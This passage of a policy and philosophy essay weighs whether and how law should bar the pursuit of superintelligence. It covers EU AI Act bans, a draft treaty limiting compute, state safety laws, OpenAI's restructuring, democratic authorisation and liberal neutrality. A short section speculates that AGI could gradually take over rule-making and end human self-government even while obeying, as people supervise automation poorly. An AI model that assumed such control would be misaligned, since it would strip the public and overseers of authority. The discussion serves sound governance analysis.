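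National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the new bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Under separate rules that EU governments and lawmakers agreed in June, people who design systems that create images of child abuse could go to prison, according to AFP's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026).

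None of the ten bans concerns AGI or superintelligence. The Act also doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions, so Tarn could train a superintelligence in a European laboratory without breaking Article 5. The European Commission must assess every year whether the list needs changing, but adding a ban would require new legislation.

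### A ban with conditions

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. The signatories include political opponents such as Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2015 that the prospect of discovery was too sweet, also signed it.

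Requiring scientific agreement addresses the danger, while requiring public support addresses the complaint that a few companies are choosing for everyone. Neither condition implies that superintelligence is worthless, and someone could sign the statement while hoping to see it built in thirty years. Stuart Russell, another signatory, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. He is partly right, because the safety condition works like a very demanding rule about methods. But even a company that had satisfied every scientist would be barred from pursuing its aim until the public agreed.

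The statement is not binding. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, went into more detail in November 2025 with a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Because an inspector can't identify a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, the draft restricts what a developer would need to build one. It forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that leading models passed years ago. It also places large collections of AI chips under monitoring and restricts some kinds of research.

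The draft limits methods to prevent an outcome, much as a government that wants to stop people making bombs may restrict the sale of certain fertilisers. Inspectors can count chips without knowing what anyone intends to do with them. But such limits also stop people with harmless aims. If Tarn left the race and wanted to train an enormous model to detect cancer, the same limit would apply. Governments haven't negotiated the draft, and it has no legal force.

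### Rules that leave the aim alone

The main American state laws on advanced AI regulate methods. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

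If California's law covered Tarn, and Tarn had promised in its framework to run an uplift trial before release, Tarn would break the law by releasing the model without one, even if nobody got hurt. The state would be enforcing a standard that Tarn wrote, without telling Tarn what to build. But a company can weaken the standard by promising less, as Anthropic did when it changed its commitment to pause.

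An outside auditor can check whether a company did what it promised. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. This would have been a rule about methods for a company that could make its model safe, but a ban on releasing the model for one that couldn't.

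In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it. An auditor working under such an agreement could give Rudd a perfect report, which would mean he had followed his procedures but would leave open whether he should be in the race.

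Some proposals about methods come closer to addressing a developer's aim. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone who decides to train or release an advanced system should show that they understand the decision well enough to make it. The decision-maker would state in writing that she understood it well enough. Others could then test whether she could explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she didn't understand and say whether it mattered.

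The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and on the argument that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. They designed tests of understanding but haven't yet given them to anybody, so we don't know how well the tests would work. If regulators adopted the method, nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence until someone could show that they understood one, even though the rule wouldn't mention that aim.

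### Holding a company to its purpose

Laws that require an aim usually hold people to one they chose themselves. Nobody has to found a charity, but its directors must spend donors' money on its charitable purpose, and a state's attorney general can take them to court if they don't. An ordinary hypothetical imperative stops applying when you give up the end, but the directors of a cancer charity must still spend its money on that cause even if they lose interest in it.

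A public benefit corporation, a business whose founding document names a public benefit, has a looser duty. In Delaware, its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects, but they needn't put it first. Shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if the directors fail to do this, but customers and members of the public can't. A company can also give up the status, and CNBC reported in 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had done so the year before.

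OpenAI combines the two forms. In October 2025 it finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the plan if certain conditions were met. One is that the directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

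That condition requires an aim and ranks it above profit, at least for part of the company's work. But OpenAI interprets its own mission day to day. The mission doesn't forbid building AGI and, on one reading, can't be achieved unless somebody builds it.

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given money. The case went to trial in 2026, and in May the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. The trial therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. Time limits on lawsuits are sensible, but a company's aims tend to change slowly, and a donor may not be sure that anything has changed until it is too late to sue.

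Among the rules and proposals below, those that would keep Tarn out of the race are the ones no developer has to obey.

| Rule or proposal | What it does | Is it binding? | Could Tarn follow it and still be first to superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Forbids ten practices | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Forbids the aim until two conditions hold | No | Not until they hold |
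| Draft treaty | Limits methods in order to block the aim | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Regulates methods | Yes, for the largest developers | Yes |
| White House accord | Regulates methods | No | Yes |
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | Require an aim | Yes, for OpenAI only | If Tarn were under them, yes, provided that it served the mission |

### Asking the public first

Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether pursuing AGI is "the kind of aim democracies should allow". At first pass, they think it isn't. They reason roughly as follows:

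1. AGI could change economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
2. In a democracy, people should govern together as equals, at least through their representatives.
3. AGI isn't inevitable, since societies have slowed or stopped other technologies, such as human cloning.
4. At present a few people at very few companies are making the choice.
5. It is therefore undemocratic to let those companies pursue AGI on their own authority.

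Lazar and Pascal conclude that AI needs a democratic "greenlight" as well as guardrails. They would want a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones if voters did choose AGI. Companies that invite the public's views still decide which views to ask for, and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will expect to set the agenda.

Inventions such as the printing press have often changed everyone's life without being put to a vote, and a society that required permission for every important invention would have had fewer of them. Lazar and Pascal need a reason to treat AGI differently, and the best one is that a mistake might be impossible to undo. Legislators could regulate cars after seeing their effects, but they might not be able to do the same with a system that had taken over most of the work of government.

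Societies can stop a technology, as they did with human cloning, but AGI would be harder to stop. Far less money depended on cloning people, and no country feared that a rival would gain military supremacy from it. It is also unclear which public would have to agree to AGI. If Americans voted for it by a large majority, people in Kenya would share the danger without having had a vote.

A vote in favour would answer the complaint that companies are choosing for everyone, but not Lazar and Pascal's other argument, which is about AGI itself. A system that was better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at governing too. Clubs, companies and public agencies would be tempted to let it enforce their rules, then write them, and finally decide what the rules were for. People could lose control of their common affairs, and democracy could end, even if the AGI did exactly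 what it was told. Lazar and Pascal don't think human supervisors would prevent this, because decades of work on automation suggest that people supervise automated systems badly.

This is a good reason to worry about how a democracy would use AGI, but the temptation may be easier to resist than they expect. Countries could already let economists set every tax rate, but they don't, because voters want a say even in matters that experts understand better. In later slides of *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar stresses how widely the possible outcomes vary. AI-enabled authoritarianism might dominate the world, but AI might also be our best hope of escaping the crises that liberal democracies already face. If so, refusing to build AGI also carries a risk, and voters would have to weigh it against the risk of building AGI.

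### Calves, cathedrals and strangers

Rudd might object that no government, however democratic, should tell people what is worth wanting. Many liberals would agree. Ronald Dworkin argued in "Liberalism" (1978) that a government treats its citizens as equals only if its decisions are, as far as possible, independent of any view about what makes a life good. Some people live for prayer and others for football, and if officials may rank these ends, they are likely to rank their own highest. On this view, a legislature's belief that building greater minds is an arrogant ambition is not a legitimate reason to ban superintelligence.

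John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) shows what a government of this kind may still do. A man may kill his own calf at home, so the state may not stop him from killing it as a sacrifice. But if disease has reduced the herds, the state may forbid everyone to slaughter calves until the numbers recover. The state may do this even though the ban also prevents the sacrifice, because its purpose is to restore the herds rather than to regulate religion.

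A similar reason could justify a ban on superintelligence. The state wouldn't need to decide whether Rudd's ambition was noble or foolish, because it could point to the strangers he would endanger. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, and he counted a definite risk of damage as harm.

However, how much risk is acceptable depends partly on why it is taken, as with the surgeon who operates to win a bet. A legislature that lets hospitals handle radioactive material but won't let Rudd take a 5% chance of killing a great many people has, in effect, compared the value of medicine with the value of winning. So a state that appeals to risk still has to judge ends to some extent.

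A liberal can reply that the state should count only benefits that people have reason to want whatever else they live for, such as health, safety and income. It could then count cures in favour of Rudd's project but not his pleasure in winning. It also wouldn't count the wish of Tarn's founder that a greater mind should exist. She may believe that nothing in the universe matters more, but other people don't have to risk their lives for her belief, just as they don't have to pay for her cathedral. This seems a fair way to judge a risk, and officials don't have to say that she is wrong about what matters.

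Some liberals, such as Joseph Raz, reject neutrality. Raz thought governments may encourage worthwhile pursuits and discourage empty ones, for instance through subsidies and taxes, but should use coercion only to prevent harm. He and Dworkin might disagree about whether to fund Tarn's work on flood warnings but agree about when to stop Tarn from racing.

In any case, neutrality protects companies less than people. A state that bans someone's religion takes away part of that person's life, whereas Tarn is a company and has no life of its own. It exists because a government registered it and limited its owners' liability for its debts. Restricting Tarn could affect its founders' lives, but they could do much of what they love about their work even under quite strict limits.

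The objection is more persuasive as a warning about power. Bullock (2025) warns in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI might help make the state despotic or might leave it too weak to govern. A ban on superintelligence could lead towards either outcome. A government that watched every large collection of chips closely enough to enforce a ban could misuse that power, while one that couldn't enforce a ban might be unable to protect anybody.

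### Everyone the system affects

Economists call what Rudd does to strangers an *externality*, which is an uncompensated effect on people who haven't agreed to it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the idea to separate two meanings of "aligned" as applied to AI systems. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, and *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts to keep people on a social network. It succeeds, but it also makes politics much more polarised, and Mark carries on when he finds out. His system has direct alignment but not social alignment.

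Their distinction concerns systems' objectives, but it also matters for developers'. Suppose Rudd solved every technical problem and built a superintelligence that obeyed him perfectly. It would have direct alignment, but everyone else would be at the mercy of a man who doesn't care what happens to them. Better engineering would only make him more effective. A developer therefore can't answer an objection to its aims by showing that its systems do what it wants.

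In principle, an operator who cared about everyone's welfare as much as his own would solve the problem. But Korinek and Balwit add that this supposed altruist becomes a dictator if he misjudges what society wants or if society changes its mind. A company that promises to benefit humanity and decides by itself what humanity wants runs the same risk.

Society may not have a single answer, however. Korinek and Balwit cite the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank a ban on superintelligence, a licence for careful developers, and no rule.

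| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who fear the technology most | Ban | Licence | No rule |
| Those who trust regulators | Licence | No rule | Ban |
| Those who distrust big companies | No rule | Ban | Licence |

The voters who distrust big companies put the licence last because they think only big companies could afford one. Two groups out of three prefer a ban to a licence, two prefer a licence to no rule, and two prefer no rule to a ban. Whatever the legislature chooses, a majority would prefer another option. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few plausible conditions and always avoid such cycles, unless it lets one person decide everything. Lazar and Pascal want an AI future that we have "consciously chosen together", but in a case like this the result might depend on the order of the legislature's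 votes.

Korinek and Balwit think society can still make some judgements, because people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. In their account, a system is socially aligned if it respects the comparisons on which people generally agree. Where there is no general agreement, society may agree to leave the choice to the operator, or it may have to settle the conflict through politics. They suggest that almost everyone would support basic safety measures to avoid human extinction, and might also agree that nobody should replace all human labour without making sure that people had enough to live on.

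So others can rule out a reckless race without ranking Tarn's cancer and flood projects. Ruling out some aims is much less intrusive than choosing one for Tarn, and needs much less agreement.

Not every externality calls for a ban, either. Companies that compete for customers hurt each other, and society accepts this because customers gain. If Tarn beat Rudd by building a better product, Rudd would have no complaint. Korinek and Balwit prefer a tax when an activity is harmful only in excess, and the tax can also raise money for the people the activity harms. A tax on automation might work for lost jobs, but a tax wouldn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to compensate.

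### What a ban implies about the aim

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the practices in Article 5 are unacceptable because of their potential risks to European values and fundamental rights. That explanation can cover quite different kinds of ban. The ban on systems designed to make child abuse material expresses a judgement that the aim is wrong. It applies however carefully the designers work, and hardly anyone would want to lift it if the technology became more reliable. The ban on intimate images depends on consent. The same picture may be lawful if the person in it freely agreed, so the wrong lies in making it without their agreement.

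A ban on superintelligence that ended once it was safe and the public wanted it would imply less about developers' aims. Similarly, a physics student who wants to build a nuclear reactor in her garage has an admirable ambition, but the law should still stop her. Her neighbours can object to her building it next to their houses without thinking she is irrational or wicked, and she may get to build one if she joins a laboratory with proper shielding.

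A ban needn't imply that each developer would be doing wrong without it. One fishing boat may do no harm to a stock of cod that a thousand boats would destroy, and a fisherman who obeys a quota isn't admitting that he did anything wrong. Companies that are racing only because their competitors are might welcome a ban that bound them all.

Even if an aim is bad, it doesn't follow that the law should forbid it. A man who spends years planning to humiliate his brother at a family wedding has a rotten aim, but it isn't a matter for the police. Pursuing the record for the most parameters is pointless, but it doesn't need to be a crime. A critic can call an aim bad without meeting the requirements for a ban. Legislators need evidence that a court could check, a penalty that fits, and some confidence that enforcement won't do more harm than the aim itself.

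Once a ban is in force, the threat of a fine can give Rudd a reason to stop, even on Williams's view, but it doesn't show that he was mistaken about what to want. If he moved his company to a country without the ban, he would no longer have that reason, but the danger to strangers would be just as great.
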